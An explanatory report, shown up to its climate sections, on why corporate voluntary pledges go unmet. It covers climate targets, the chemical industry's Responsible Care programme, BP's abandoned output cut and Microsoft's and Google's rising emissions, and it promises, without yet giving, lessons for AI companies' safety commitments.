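# Why corporate voluntary pledges often go unmet: climate, recycling and self-driving promises, and what they suggest for AI safety

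## What a voluntary pledge is and how to judge whether it was kept

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company to do or achieve something that no law requires of it. Companies have made such promises about greenhouse gas emissions, recycled packaging, toxic chemicals, driverless cars and, more recently, the safety of artificial intelligence. Among 1,972 large companies, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, found that the number with a pledge to reach net zero emissions (to add no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than they remove) rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. Pledges appeal partly because laws are slow to make and expensive to enforce, while a pledge leaves the company free to choose its own method (Barth, Brau and colleagues, *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, a set of policy briefs from a European research network).

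Pledges come in three kinds. An *outcome target* is a promise to reach a measured result by a date, such as 25% recycled plastic in a company's bottles by 2015. A *conduct pledge* is a promise to do something within the company's own power, such as publishing safety test results before releasing a product. A *technology forecast* is a statement that a product that does not yet exist will be ready by a date, such as a carmaker's announcement that it will have a self-driving car within five years. A forecast is a prediction, not a promise, but companies announce both in a similar tone, and customers and investors act on both. For much the same reason, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI developers' commitments, asks developers to distinguish their plans from their binding commitments.

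A company can do what it pledged without achieving the intended outcome. In 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association set up Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that its codes specified inputs but not outputs. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a member could comply by using less paper in its offices. Conversely, a company can do everything in its power and still miss an outcome target because the result depends on suppliers, customers or governments.

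### From announcement to deadline

Suppose a company announces in 2015 that by 2020 it will cut its emissions to 20% below their 2015 level. A usable announcement specifies the size of the cut, the starting point, the deadline and which emissions count. The company might count only emissions from its own sites and the energy it buys, or it might include those of its suppliers and customers. It might also promise a cut per dollar of revenue instead of a cut in tonnes. Dietz and Hastreiter note that a rise in its selling prices would then improve the figure even if its emissions didn't fall.

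Each year the company reports its progress. Suppose the cut is 4% in 2016, 6% in 2017 and 7% in 2018. A straight line to the target would have required 12% by 2018. The pledge can then end in several ways. It is *met* if the 2020 figures show a cut of 20% or more. It is *missed* if the company's own figures for 2020 show a smaller cut, say 11%. It is *dropped* if the company stops reporting on it, or withdraws it before the deadline, without showing that it met the target. It is *revised* if the company replaces it with a pledge that has a later date, a lower number or a narrower scope, such as 20% by 2030. It is *impossible to verify* if the wording was too loose, or the published data too thin, for an outsider to tell whether the company met the target.

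Loose wording is common. *Voluntary Commitments Made by the World's Largest Companies Focus on Recycling* (2022), a Duke University study, examined what 973 companies had promised about plastic pollution between 2015 and 2020. About 72% had made some commitment. Of the companies that belonged to a voluntary environmental programme, 67% had made a measurable commitment with a date, compared with 17% of the others. Thin disclosure also makes pledges hard to judge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) could score the companies only on what they had made public.

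A conduct pledge often has no deadline and applies each time the occasion arises, so a company that promises test results before every release can keep its word nine times and break it on the tenth. Some other pledges are not due yet. Most net zero pledges run to 2050, and until then an outsider can judge only the interim reports.

### How to count the dropped ones

Dropped pledges are the main difficulty in calculating a failure rate. Suppose 100 companies made pledges due in 2020, and 50 met them, 20 missed them and 30 dropped them. The failure rate is 50% if dropped pledges count as failures, but about 29% if they are left out.

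| Treatment of the 30 dropped pledges | Failures | Pledges counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as successes | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Left out | 20 | 70 | 29% |
| Counted as failures | 50 | 100 | 50% |

The companies are the same in every row. Leaving out the dropped pledges assumes that they failed at the same rate as the pledges with a known result, which is hard to believe. A company that has met its target loses nothing by announcing it and usually gets some good press, so silence is a reason to suspect a miss. It isn't proof, because companies also merge, go bankrupt, sell the division that made the promise, or change their reporting format. It is therefore more accurate to give the failure rate as a range, here 20% to 50%, and say that the true rate is probably toward the upper end. Readers of a study of 1,041 firms' climate targets, the largest such count for climate, face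 the same choice about how to treat dropped pledges.

Revised pledges can hide failures too. If 10 of the 50 companies in the "met" group lowered their targets in 2018 and reached only the lower ones, the upper figure becomes 60% when measured against the original promises. It is fairest to judge a pledge by its original wording and note any revision.

### Why "met" does not mean "caused by the pledge"

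A company may promise what it was going to do anyway. Companies with capable managers, cheap options for cutting emissions or investors pressing for cuts are more likely both to make a pledge and to improve without one. Simply comparing companies that pledged with those that didn't therefore overstates the effect of pledging.

Dietz and Hastreiter tried to get round this by matching companies that adopted a net zero pledge with similar companies that had not, then comparing how each group changed between the years before adoption and the years after. If both groups cut emissions at the same pace, the pledge had no visible effect. They found little evidence of large or immediate cuts after adoption. The estimates mostly pointed toward lower emissions but were too imprecise to distinguish a slow effect from none. Some of the more demanding management practices did improve among adopters, but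 often starting before the formal pledge, and companies with stronger climate management were more likely to pledge in the first place. The emissions data end in 2023 at the latest, so these findings cover only the first few years of pledges that have decades left to run.

King and Lenox followed about 1,500 American chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, including members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme. Total emissions, weighted by the toxicity of each chemical, fell by nearly half, so a company that only kept pace with the industry could easily have met a pledge to cut its emissions by 40%. Yet Responsible Care members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. The slower pace was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were more confident that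 the programme did not speed up its members' progress than that it did harm. They also raise the possibility that the programme helped indirectly by drawing public attention to companies outside it, in which case comparing the two groups understates its effect. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, which draws on a range of case studies, concludes that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches is "often questionable".

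A pledge can also change what a company does even if the company misses it. A company that aims for a 20% cut and reaches 11%, for example, may have done more than it would have without the target.

### The keeping condition

Whether a company keeps a pledge depends, to a first approximation, on whether keeping it costs more than breaking it. In symbols, the company keeps the pledge when

C ≤ B + p × L

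where C is the cost of keeping it, B the company's own benefit from doing so, p the chance that a breach is noticed, and L the loss if it is. The product p × L is the expected penalty.

In an invented example, keeping a pledge costs a company $10 million (C) and saves it $4 million in energy. If the company breaks the pledge, there is an even chance (p = 0.5) that word gets out and it loses $8 million in sales. Keeping the pledge is therefore worth $4 million + 0.5 × $8 million = $8 million, which is less than it costs, so the company breaks it. If an independent auditor starts checking and p rises to 0.8, keeping the pledge is worth $4 million + 0.8 × $8 million = $10.4 million, and the company keeps it. If the price of clean equipment then pushes C up to $12 million, the company breaks the pledge even with the auditor.

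Barth and colleagues list what can go into B: lower fuel and material bills, easier recruitment, smoother relations with neighbours and regulators, customers who will pay extra for a green product, and the avoidance of regulation. But only benefits that depend on *keeping* the pledge belong there. If a company gets good press for announcing a pledge and nobody checks afterwards, that press gives it no reason to spend anything on keeping the pledge. King and Lenox describe the result as symbolic adoption, in which a firm follows a standard outwardly without changing what it does.

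The condition is a simplification. It treats the company as a single decision-maker that knows the financial costs and benefits and weighs them, whereas real managers also keep promises out of habit or fear of embarrassment, and break them through neglect. It also assumes that the pledge is feasible. If a company forecasts a product that nobody knows how to build, no budget will produce it on time, and comparing costs and benefits is irrelevant. The terms also change, because a company estimates C when it announces the pledge but pays it years later, perhaps under a different chief executive. A broken pledge therefore doesn't prove that the company was insincere when it made it. In each of the cases that follow, from climate to AI, the question is which term changed.

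### Cheap talk, free riding and the threat of regulation

Economists have studied the parts of this condition separately. They call messages *cheap talk* if they cost nothing to send, do not bind the sender and cannot be verified. Such messages may still change what the listener believes. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) show when such a promise should be believed. Suppose Susan and Roberto share a project. If both work hard, each gets 7, and if both slack, each gets 6. If only one works hard, the slacker gets 8 and the worker gets 5. Susan promises to work hard. If Roberto works hard, she gets 7 by keeping her promise and 8 by breaking it. If he slacks, she gets 5 by keeping it and 6 by breaking it. She does better by breaking it either way, and she wants him to believe her whatever she intends, so her promise gives him no reason to expect her to work hard. Farrell and Rabin argue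 that a credible promise must be *self-committing*, meaning that the listener's belief in it gives the speaker a reason to keep it. Telling a friend which restaurant you are going to is self-committing, because once your friend is on the way there, you want to be there too.

Talk can still convey a good deal when interests overlap, and people in experiments keep their word more often than the theory predicts. The economists Crawford and Sobel showed that when a speaker has some incentive to exaggerate, but not too much, the messages that remain credible are imprecise. Their model is about private information, not promises, but it may partly explain why so many corporate pledges are vague.

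*Free riding* means enjoying the benefit of a joint pledge while leaving the burden to others. Responsible Care made free riding tempting because the benefit its members shared was a reputation. Most of the public did not tell one chemical company from another, and favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, a decade that included the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) makes the general point that the harm from failed self-regulation often falls on the whole industry and not on the firm that failed.

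When firms make a joint promise, each may gain more by leaving the work to the others. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and each firm's clean-up costs it $10 million and improves the industry's standing by $30 million, shared equally. A firm's own benefit (B) from its clean-up is then $3 million, far below its cost (C). If all ten clean up, each receives $30 million and nets $20 million, but a firm that leaves the work to the other nine receives $27 million and spends nothing. King and Lenox note that a company as large as DuPont may have enough at stake to act regardless. For the others, much depends on penalties. At the time of King and Lenox's study, members of Responsible Care graded their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short. For such cases, AI Lab Watch suggests that a company promise to act if it gets assurance that all its rivals will too,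 and explain what would count as assurance.

*Forestalling regulation* means restraining oneself to head off a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model it as a game with three stages. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. After seeing this, consumers decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for regulation. Then the firms produce and sell. If the voluntary cut is large enough, consumers don't lobby. The strategy works only when the cost of organising is in a middle range, because a very high cost removes the threat of regulation and a very low one means that no cut the firms can afford will satisfy consumers. As evidence, the paper cites seventeen toxic chemicals, unregulated at the time, whose releases in the United States fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states with more conservation group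 members per head, the paper's stand-in for the threat of regulation, even after it corrected for the chance that pollution drives people to join such groups.

Even small voluntary steps may be enough to head off regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation, most of all when every company in the industry had joined. Maxwell and his co-authors, however, assume that the voluntary cut is binding, for example because the firm has built it into its plant, whereas a pledge is usually only an announcement. If the announcement alone makes legislators lose interest, avoided regulation is no longer part of B, and the company has one less reason to pay C when the deadline comes.

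## Climate targets: credit for the announcement, little penalty for the miss

Most corporate climate pledges are not due yet, but an earlier batch expired in 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, January 2025) traced the outcomes of these targets at 1,041 companies, which together directly emitted 2.5 billion tons of greenhouse gas in 2020, about 5% of the world total. Most of the companies reported success, but nearly a third never disclosed how their target had turned out. The researchers detected no general penalty for companies that reported missing their targets.

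### What the targets measured

Companies sort their emissions into three *scopes*. Scope 1 comes directly from things the company owns or controls, such as furnaces and delivery vans. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 is everything else, from a supplier's factory to a customer's use and disposal of the product. Scope 3 makes up most of the total at many companies and is hard to measure because the data come from businesses the company does not control, according to *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026), a summary of research by the Conference Board, an American business research group. At the food manufacturer Kraft Heinz, for example, suppliers accounted for roughly 80% of the carbon footprint. A company can therefore meet a target for scopes 1 and 2 while its total footprint grows.

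An *absolute target* limits the number of tonnes emitted. An *intensity target* limits emissions per unit of something else, such as a tonne of product or a dollar of revenue. If an airline emitting 1 million tonnes a year cuts its emissions per tonne carried by 17% but carries 30% more, it meets a 17% intensity target while its total emissions rise about 8%, to 1.08 million tonnes. Similarly, according to Finnair's *Sustainability Report 2019*, the airline's emissions for each tonne of paying load flown one kilometre had fallen 27.4% since 2005, while its total emissions had grown. Intensity targets can be useful, since an efficient company that takes business from a dirtier rival may reduce emissions overall, but a growing business can meet them more easily than absolute targets.

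### How the 1,041 companies fared

The data come from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, a nonprofit that sends companies an annual questionnaire about their climate policies. Companies report whether they had an emissions target that year, what it covered and how much of it they had completed. Jiang and colleagues kept targets that had a 2020 deadline, ran for more than three years, and covered more than 80% of the company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. Where a company had several targets of the same type for the same scope, they kept the one with the broadest coverage. The average target covered 98% of the relevant emissions and called for a cut of about 24%. By leaving out scope 3, the researchers selected the targets most within a company's control, so the success rate is probably higher than it would be for climate pledges in general.

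The researchers counted a target as achieved if the company's last report on it showed 100% completion or listed it as "achieved", even if that was before 2020. They counted it as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 and had fallen short. They classed it as "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before 2021 without having met it, but kept answering CDP's questionnaire. They excluded companies that stopped responding to CDP altogether, reasoning that a merger or other outside event was probably the cause.

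By these rules, 633 companies (60.8%) achieved their targets, 88 (8.5%) failed, and 320 (30.7%) had targets that disappeared. *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*, an article in the sustainability trade publication Trellis, swapped the first two numbers and reported 633 failures.

Finnair is one company whose climate targets have disappeared. In 2017 it announced that by 2020 it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% from the 2013 level. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* reports that when 2020 arrived, the airline's financial statements did not mention the target. Finnair had also set targets to roughly halve its absolute emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. The pandemic then cut air travel so sharply that emissions fell below the 2025 target in 2020, though Finnair acknowledged that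 this had come with unacceptable social and economic harm. Neither of those goals is on Finnair's current list of commitments. The list instead returns to an intensity target, a 34.5% cut between 2023 and 2033, and sets net zero for 2050, five years later than before.

Some of the 320 disappearances happened because companies replaced the 2020 target with a more demanding one for a later year, while in other cases companies apparently removed a target they expected to miss. On average, these companies cut emissions about as much as those that met their targets, but they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

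Where these companies had set absolute targets, Jiang and colleagues could work out the missing result by comparing each target with the emissions the company reported for 2020. They found that 63.2% would have missed. Columbia News Service puts the number of companies in this group at 117, which makes about 74 misses. The researchers could not do the same for intensity targets because they did not have the output or revenue figures for 2020.

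The failure rate depends on what one assumes about the 320:

| Assumption about the 320 disappeared targets | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None failed | 88 of 1,041 | 8.5% |
| Left out of the count | 88 of 721 | 12% |
| 63.2% failed | 290 of 1,041 | 28% |
| All failed | 408 of 1,041 | 39% |

The 28% figure is the most reasonable single estimate, but it assumes that the other 203 companies missed as often as the 117 whose results the researchers could calculate. The rate would be 16% if all 203 had met their targets and 35% if none had. Intensity targets are easier for a growing company to meet, so 28% may be somewhat high. However, one counting rule lowers the estimate. A company that achieved one target and quietly dropped another counts as a success, because the "disappeared" group contains only companies with no achieved or failed target. Even if every disappearance counts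 as a failure, about six in ten companies reported doing what they promised.

Success was least common in the materials and energy industries. About 14% of materials companies reported failure, the highest share of any industry. Only two energy companies did, but about 39% had targets that disappeared, again the highest share. Counting only admitted failures would therefore make energy companies look unusually reliable.

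### Few people learned of the misses

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that had missed their climate targets. Only 26 of the 78 acknowledged the miss, and 16 of those used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Readers of the other ten had to compare the target with the result themselves. Twelve companies in the whole sample issued a press release about the outcome of their target, and all twelve had met it.

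The researchers then searched two business news databases for stories about the outcomes. They found coverage of 48 of the 633 companies that met their targets (about 8%), 3 of the 88 that failed and none of the 320 whose targets disappeared. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang's summary of an earlier version of the research, counted only 14 stories about successes but the same three failures. The search relied on keywords in headlines, so it would have missed stories with unusual headlines, as well as those in newspapers outside the databases. The press mostly ignored how targets ended, and what it did report often came from the companies. Every company that put out a press release got coverage, and the three companies whose failures made the news had already admitted them in their sustainability reports.

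Outsiders cannot easily find the missing information. Lu told Columbia News Service that the researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the companies whose targets disappeared. CDP has also removed a limited search function that let the public look up some companies' answers, although it still licenses the data to academics at a discount.

### Looking for a penalty

Jiang and colleagues tested for four possible penalties when a company misses a climate target: a fall in its share price, a lower environmental rating, a more negative tone in press coverage, and more shareholder proposals on environmental matters.

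To see whether share prices reacted, they looked at three dates when investors could have learned the outcome: 11 October 2021, when CDP released the companies' answers to investors; the day a company published its sustainability report; and the day a news story appeared. They measured the *abnormal return* around each date, which is the part of a share's price change that isn't explained by the movement of the whole market. They found no significant reaction over three days.

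For the other three, they made the same kind of before-and-after comparison as Dietz and Hastreiter, but between companies that failed and companies that succeeded. They used environmental ratings from two firms, MSCI and Refinitiv, and a commercial index of press sentiment. They found no statistically significant penalty in any of the comparisons. These results are much stronger evidence against a large, general penalty than against a small one, which the researchers could have missed with only 88 failures. This was especially likely for shareholder proposals, which they could study only in the United States, where fewer than 20 of the failed companies were based.

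Announcing a target, by contrast, brought a measurable reward. After companies announced their 2020 targets, their longer-term press sentiment scores and their environmental ratings from both firms rose significantly. Announcements also got more coverage than outcomes, with stories about 89 companies against 51. Share prices did not respond to the announcements, so the credit came from raters and journalists, with no measurable reward from investors. Some of that credit may have been for other environmental work the companies were doing at the time. Still, raters and the press seem to have believed the targets, or at least given credit for having one, and then not checked whether companies met them.

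Credit for announcing a target, with little penalty for missing it, might attract companies with no serious intention of cutting emissions. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set their first target in later years tended to have worse prior environmental records than early adopters. They suggest that the latecomers had noticed how small the penalty for missing a target was. A simpler explanation is that the greenest companies would have set targets first anyway, and the comparison isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

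### Could something else explain the lack of a penalty?

More ambitious targets were not more likely to fail, which weakens the idea that observers forgave companies for missing because their targets were so ambitious. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (2025) also cites earlier research in which companies with more difficult targets completed a higher percentage of them. When Jiang and colleagues split the failures by ambition, they found one penalty. Companies that had missed an *unambitious* target had significantly lower MSCI environmental scores than those that had succeeded. MSCI may have treated missing an easy target differently from missing a hard one, but with so many comparisons, one significant result could also be chance.

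To check whether observers had excused companies because of COVID-19, the researchers repeated the tests without the industries whose revenue changed most between 2019 and 2020, and again found no significant penalty. They also found none when they kept only industries with above-average emissions, where a miss should matter most to investors. In case investors had seen the failures coming, the researchers looked for an earlier reaction, but found none when companies reported in 2018 and 2019 that they were behind schedule. Each test uses a smaller group or an indirect measure, so together they make these alternative explanations less likely but don't rule them out.

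### What a miss costs on average

These results allow a rough estimate of the expected penalty in the keeping condition, C ≤ B + p × L. The chance that a miss gets into the news (p) is 3/88, or 3.4%. For the loss (L) there are only two figures. Jiang and colleagues measured the abnormal return at two of the three companies in the news, from the day before the story to ten days after it. Kraft Heinz lost 5.8% and the delivery company FedEx lost 4.2%, an average of 5.0%. The expected loss is then

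0.034 × 5.0% ≈ 0.17% of the company's market value,

or about $17 million for a company worth $10 billion. If meeting the target would cost that company $50 million more than it saves in energy and other benefits, it comes out $33 million ahead by missing. If every miss made the news, the expected loss would be $500 million and the company would do better to meet the target.

Two cases can't establish cause, and other news could have moved the share prices over twelve trading days. Over the shorter window, the researchers found no significant reaction to news stories about outcomes. They give no return for the third company, the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three companies are large, and a smaller one might lose less or attract no coverage. The $17 million is best read as an illustration of how a low p reduces the effect of even a substantial L.

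The chance of coverage also varied widely. All three companies in the news had admitted the miss in their sustainability reports. Among the 26 companies known to have done so, the chance of coverage was therefore 3/26, or 11.5%, and the same calculation gives an expected loss of about $58 million. None of the other 62 failed companies, or the 320 whose targets disappeared, made the news, so both estimates are zero for them. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that a manager who expects to miss a target has good reason to keep quiet about it. Kraft Heinz and FedEx also received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year.

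In 2017, Kraft Heinz promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions, energy use, water use and waste per ton of product by 15% by 2020. Querolo (2020) reported in Bloomberg that the company expected to miss all four goals and that it announced a new set for 2025 the same week. It also tied its managers' performance measures, up to the chief executive's, to its environmental and social goals, which gives them a personal reason to care about the next deadline.

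Kraft Heinz openly admitted the miss, but its size is hard to check. Querolo reported that emissions had risen 8% between 2015 and 2019. A year later, Smart Energy Decisions' *Kraft Heinz Publishes Update on 15% Energy Use Reduction Target* (2021) gave the company's 2020 result as a cut of 8.56% from 2015, yet emissions intensity had fallen only 3.4% since 2019. The two sets of figures cannot both be right under one method of counting, so the company presumably changed its method or recalculated the earlier years.

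When companies say nothing about a failed target, other companies also miss out on useful information. Lu told Trellis that whatever a company learned from failing is lost when the target disappears. FedEx, by contrast, explained that it had struggled partly because sustainable aviation fuel was in short supply, and several trade articles then discussed the problem.

### More disappearances where disclosure was mandatory

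In Jiang and colleagues' sample, targets disappeared at about 34% of the companies in countries that require them to publish environmental information, compared with 22% of those elsewhere. This is surprising, because one would expect companies to keep better track of their targets under such a requirement. Companies in countries with a carbon price also had more disappearances and a lower success rate.

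The researchers offer two explanations. One is that companies under mandatory disclosure face more pressure, which makes admitting a miss more damaging, so they drop the target instead. A rule that makes companies disclose their emissions but not what happened to their targets would have this effect, because it raises the expected penalty for reporting a miss but still lets companies drop targets without saying so. The other is that companies elsewhere may overstate their success because nobody is checking, in which case the difference is in the quality of the reports.

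These simple comparisons between groups of countries don't show that disclosure rules cause companies to abandon targets, because the groups also differ in many other ways, including their mix of industries. Targets failed or disappeared less often in countries with a freer press, and companies that got more media coverage on climate met their targets more often. It is unclear whether the attention caused these better outcomes, because companies with a good record may welcome it.

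### How much to trust the reported successes

The 633 successes are the companies' own claims. Jiang and colleagues checked them against the emission cuts that companies reported elsewhere in the questionnaire, and companies that had failed reported smaller cuts than those that had succeeded. The labels are therefore probably not meaningless, but the companies supplied both the labels and the emissions figures.

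Renewable energy certificates also complicate scope 2 reporting. A company can calculate the emissions from its electricity in two ways. The *location-based* method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The *market-based* method uses the company's own contracts, and lets it count electricity as clean if it has bought certificates for renewable power generated elsewhere. If a company with 40,000 tonnes of scope 1 emissions and 60,000 tonnes of scope 2 buys certificates for half its electricity, its reported total falls from 100,000 to 70,000 tonnes, a 30% cut, although it burns the same fuel and draws the same power from the same grid. The purchase may encourage someone to build a wind farm, or it may only pay the owner of an existing one. The researchers' check doesn't resolve this, because it counts the use of renewable energy as a real reduction.

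Tonello reports that between 2021 and 2025 the median scope 2 emissions of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 59% by the market-based method and 39% by the location-based one. So some of the progress came from cleaner grids and lower energy use, but a good part depended on what the companies had bought. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the phone company T-Mobile were among the companies that reported zero market-based emissions in 2025 despite substantial location-based ones.

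Companies also chose whether to set a target. Those with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than the other companies reporting to CDP, which had themselves volunteered to answer a long questionnaire. A less committed group would probably have done worse. But the pandemic lowered emissions in the final year and may have helped some companies meet their targets, as it helped Finnair meet its 2025 goal.

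### Other counts, and the targets due in 2025

*One third of businesses missed their 2020 decarbonization targets* (2022) reports that 31% of companies with absolute targets for scopes 1 and 2 missed them, a much higher share than 8.5%, although Bain & Company also used CDP data. For targets due in 2021, the share was 33%. The 31% figure is close to the 28% estimate above but only weakly confirms it, because both rely on companies' answers to CDP, Bain counted only absolute targets, and its press release doesn't state how many companies it examined or how it treated targets that had disappeared. If Bain worked out results for companies that had stopped reporting, that could explain much of the difference from 8.5%.

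No study of comparable size appears to have counted the outcomes of targets that fell due in 2025. When Trellis asked Lu what she would expect one to find, she said she hoped the results would be different. The evidence so far consists of individual cases and trends. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) gives several examples from the Net Zero Tracker, a database of climate pledges. The bank UBS moved a 2025 target to 2035 and disclosed this on page 44 of its sustainability report, where it described the old target as "replaced". Volvo lowered its 2030 target from a 75% cut to one of 65–75% and called this an "adjustment". The American retailer Tractor Supply withdrew all its carbon goals, announcing this in the last item of a five-point list. The Net Zero Tracker also found that the number of climate targets among the 30 largest food and agriculture companies held steady in 2025.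 However, companies were dropping or delaying short-term targets while longer-term pledges became more common, so more of the pledges now fall due later.

Some of these targets were probably too high from the start. Alison Taylor, a business-school professor quoted in Trellis' *It's time we all come to grips with today's emissions-reduction reality*, recalled that the usual advice five to ten years ago was to aim too high to signal ambition, even without a clear way to get there. A sustainability executive remembered company lawyers approving a first net zero pledge almost immediately, which would be unthinkable now that companies face lawsuits over such claims.

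According to Tonello, 58% of the S&P 500 companies with a scope 1 target reported flat or rising scope 1 emissions between 2021 and 2025. The share was 40% for scope 2, where certificates can lower reported emissions, and 62% for scope 3. Some of these companies may still meet their targets, since many of the targets run to 2030 or later and a company may have made its cuts before 2021. But in a Conference Board poll of corporate sustainability executives, only 24% were confident about most of their targets, and 55% named cost, returns or competition for capital as a likely reason to change or delay them.

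## Climate pledges abandoned when they became costly

In 2020 and 2021, BP, Microsoft, Google and an international alliance of banks made climate pledges whose cost (C in the keeping condition) soon rose sharply. BP has dropped its pledge and the alliance has closed. Microsoft and Google still stand by their pledges, although their emissions are far higher than when they made them. These pledges all had deadlines in 2030 or later, so none is in the count of 2020 targets, about 28% of which probably failed.

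### BP's plan to produce less oil and gas

In August 2020, BP announced that it would produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019. Output would fall from 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day (a unit that counts gas by its energy content) to around 1.5 million, according to the announcement BP filed with the American securities regulator (*Form 6-K*, 2020). Energy Monitor reported that no other oil major had a firm target to cut output. In *BP to cut production by 40% by 2030*, the green shareholder group Follow This thanked the investors who had voted for its climate resolution at BP the year before, against management's advice.

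The pledge looked fairly cheap at the time. The oil price had dropped during the pandemic, and BP based its profit targets on a price of $50 to $60 a barrel, so it did not expect to earn much from the barrels it was giving up. It also planned to make much of the cut by selling oilfields. According to S&P Global's *BP targets sale of 600,000 boe/d capacity by 2025* (2020), it expected to sell about 600,000 barrels a day of capacity within five years. An oilfield usually keeps producing under its new owner, so the plan would have reduced BP's own emissions more than global emissions.

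Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then drove up energy prices. BP's annual profit rose from $12.8 billion in 2021 to $27.7 billion in 2022, Current News reported. In February 2023, BP lowered the planned cut from 40% to 25% and raised the oil price it used for planning to $70 a barrel. It also promised to invest up to $8 billion more in oil and gas by 2030, and the same amount in its greener businesses.

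The text of this announcement, published by Hydrogen Central as *bp Integrated Energy Company strategy update*, gives a rough idea of how much C, the cost of keeping the pledge, had risen. BP expected the extra oil and gas projects to add $3–4 billion to its 2030 earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, so keeping to the original plan would have meant giving up about that much in a single year. The revision also let BP produce about 0.5 million more barrels a day in 2030, or 183 million a year. Each $10 increase in the price of a barrel therefore added about $1.8 billion a year to the revenue BP would lose by keeping the original pledge.

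BP also pointed out that its reported production in 2022, which no longer included its Russian output, was about 40% lower than its total for 2019. This was not the 40% cut it had promised, because the pledge's starting figure of 2.6 million barrels had never included BP's share of the Russian oil company Rosneft.

Some investors wanted BP to go further. In October 2023, the London hedge fund Bluebell Capital Partners wrote to BP's chairman, asking the company to spend $1.5 billion more a year on oil and gas and to stop investing in renewable power (Kumar and Hurst, *Hedge fund calls on bp to increase oil and gas investment*, 2024). It blamed BP's weak share price on the company's shift away from fossil fuels. A year later, three people with knowledge of the matter said that BP had abandoned the output target to win back investors (Hydrocarbon Processing, *bp abandons goal to cut oil output,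 resets strategy*, 2024). BP made this official in February 2025 in a footnote to *Growing shareholder value* (2025), which "retired" every aim and target first announced on 4 August 2020.

| Announcement | Expected output in 2030 (million barrels a day) | Cut from 2019 | Oil price used for planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | about 1.5 | 40% | $50–60 (2020 money) |
| February 2023 | about 2.0 | 25% | $70 (2021 money) |
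| February 2025 | 2.3–2.5 | 4–12% | $70 (2024 money) |

Higher prices can explain the revision in 2023 but not the withdrawal in 2025. BP was still planning on $70 a barrel, which after inflation was less than it had assumed two years earlier. The bigger change was among investors. *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment* (Alliance News, 2025) reports that BP's share price had lagged behind that of its rival Shell in recent years. BP also expected lower returns from green investments than from oil. In 2023 it expected 6–8% from renewable power, and in 2025 more than 15% from oil and gas, though it may not have calculated the two in the same way. Investors who had once rewarded the pledge now counted it against the company, so B in the keeping condition had shrunk as well.

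The pledge affected BP's decisions while it lasted. Gordon Birrell, who runs its oil and gas production, told an interviewer that the company had had "no need" to push ahead with many large new projects while it was planning to shrink, according to Argus Media. BP also beat its 2025 target of cutting emissions from its own operations by 20% from 2019 levels. By early 2025 it had cut them by about 38%, although it loosened its 2030 aim from a 50% cut to one of 45–50%. Operational cuts are easier for an oil company to accept because it can make many of them without selling less oil.

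### Microsoft and Google: pledges made before the AI boom

In 2020, Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030, removing more carbon from the atmosphere than it emits. The following year, Google set what it calls an "ambition" to reach net zero by 2030. It planned to halve its emissions from their 2019 level and invest in carbon removal. Both pledges cover emissions from suppliers and customers (scope 3) as well as from the companies' own operations.

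| | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Base-year emissions | 12.9 million tonnes (financial year 2020) | about 8 million tonnes (2019) |
| Latest emissions | 20.3 million tonnes (financial year 2025) | about 14–15 million tonnes (2025) |
| Change since the base year | up 58% | up more than 80% |

The Microsoft figures come from its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026), and the percentage for Google comes from Trellis. The Google tonnages are estimates based on ratios in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), a summary by Google's chief sustainability officer. Brandt writes that Google avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, seven times its 2019 footprint, and that another 41 million tonnes was roughly three times its current footprint. These footprints leave out some supply-chain emissions that Google excludes from its climate goals. If Google's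 emissions are 80% above the 2019 level, it would have to cut them by about 72% in five years to reach half that level.

Both companies' emissions rose mainly because they are building data centres, largely for AI. Construction uses steel, concrete and computer chips, and the emissions from making them fall under scope 3. Google's supply-chain emissions rose by 25% in 2025, partly because many of its suppliers are in Asian countries with little carbon-free electricity. Once the data centres open, the emissions from generating their electricity fall under scope 2. Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, the largest increase in its history.

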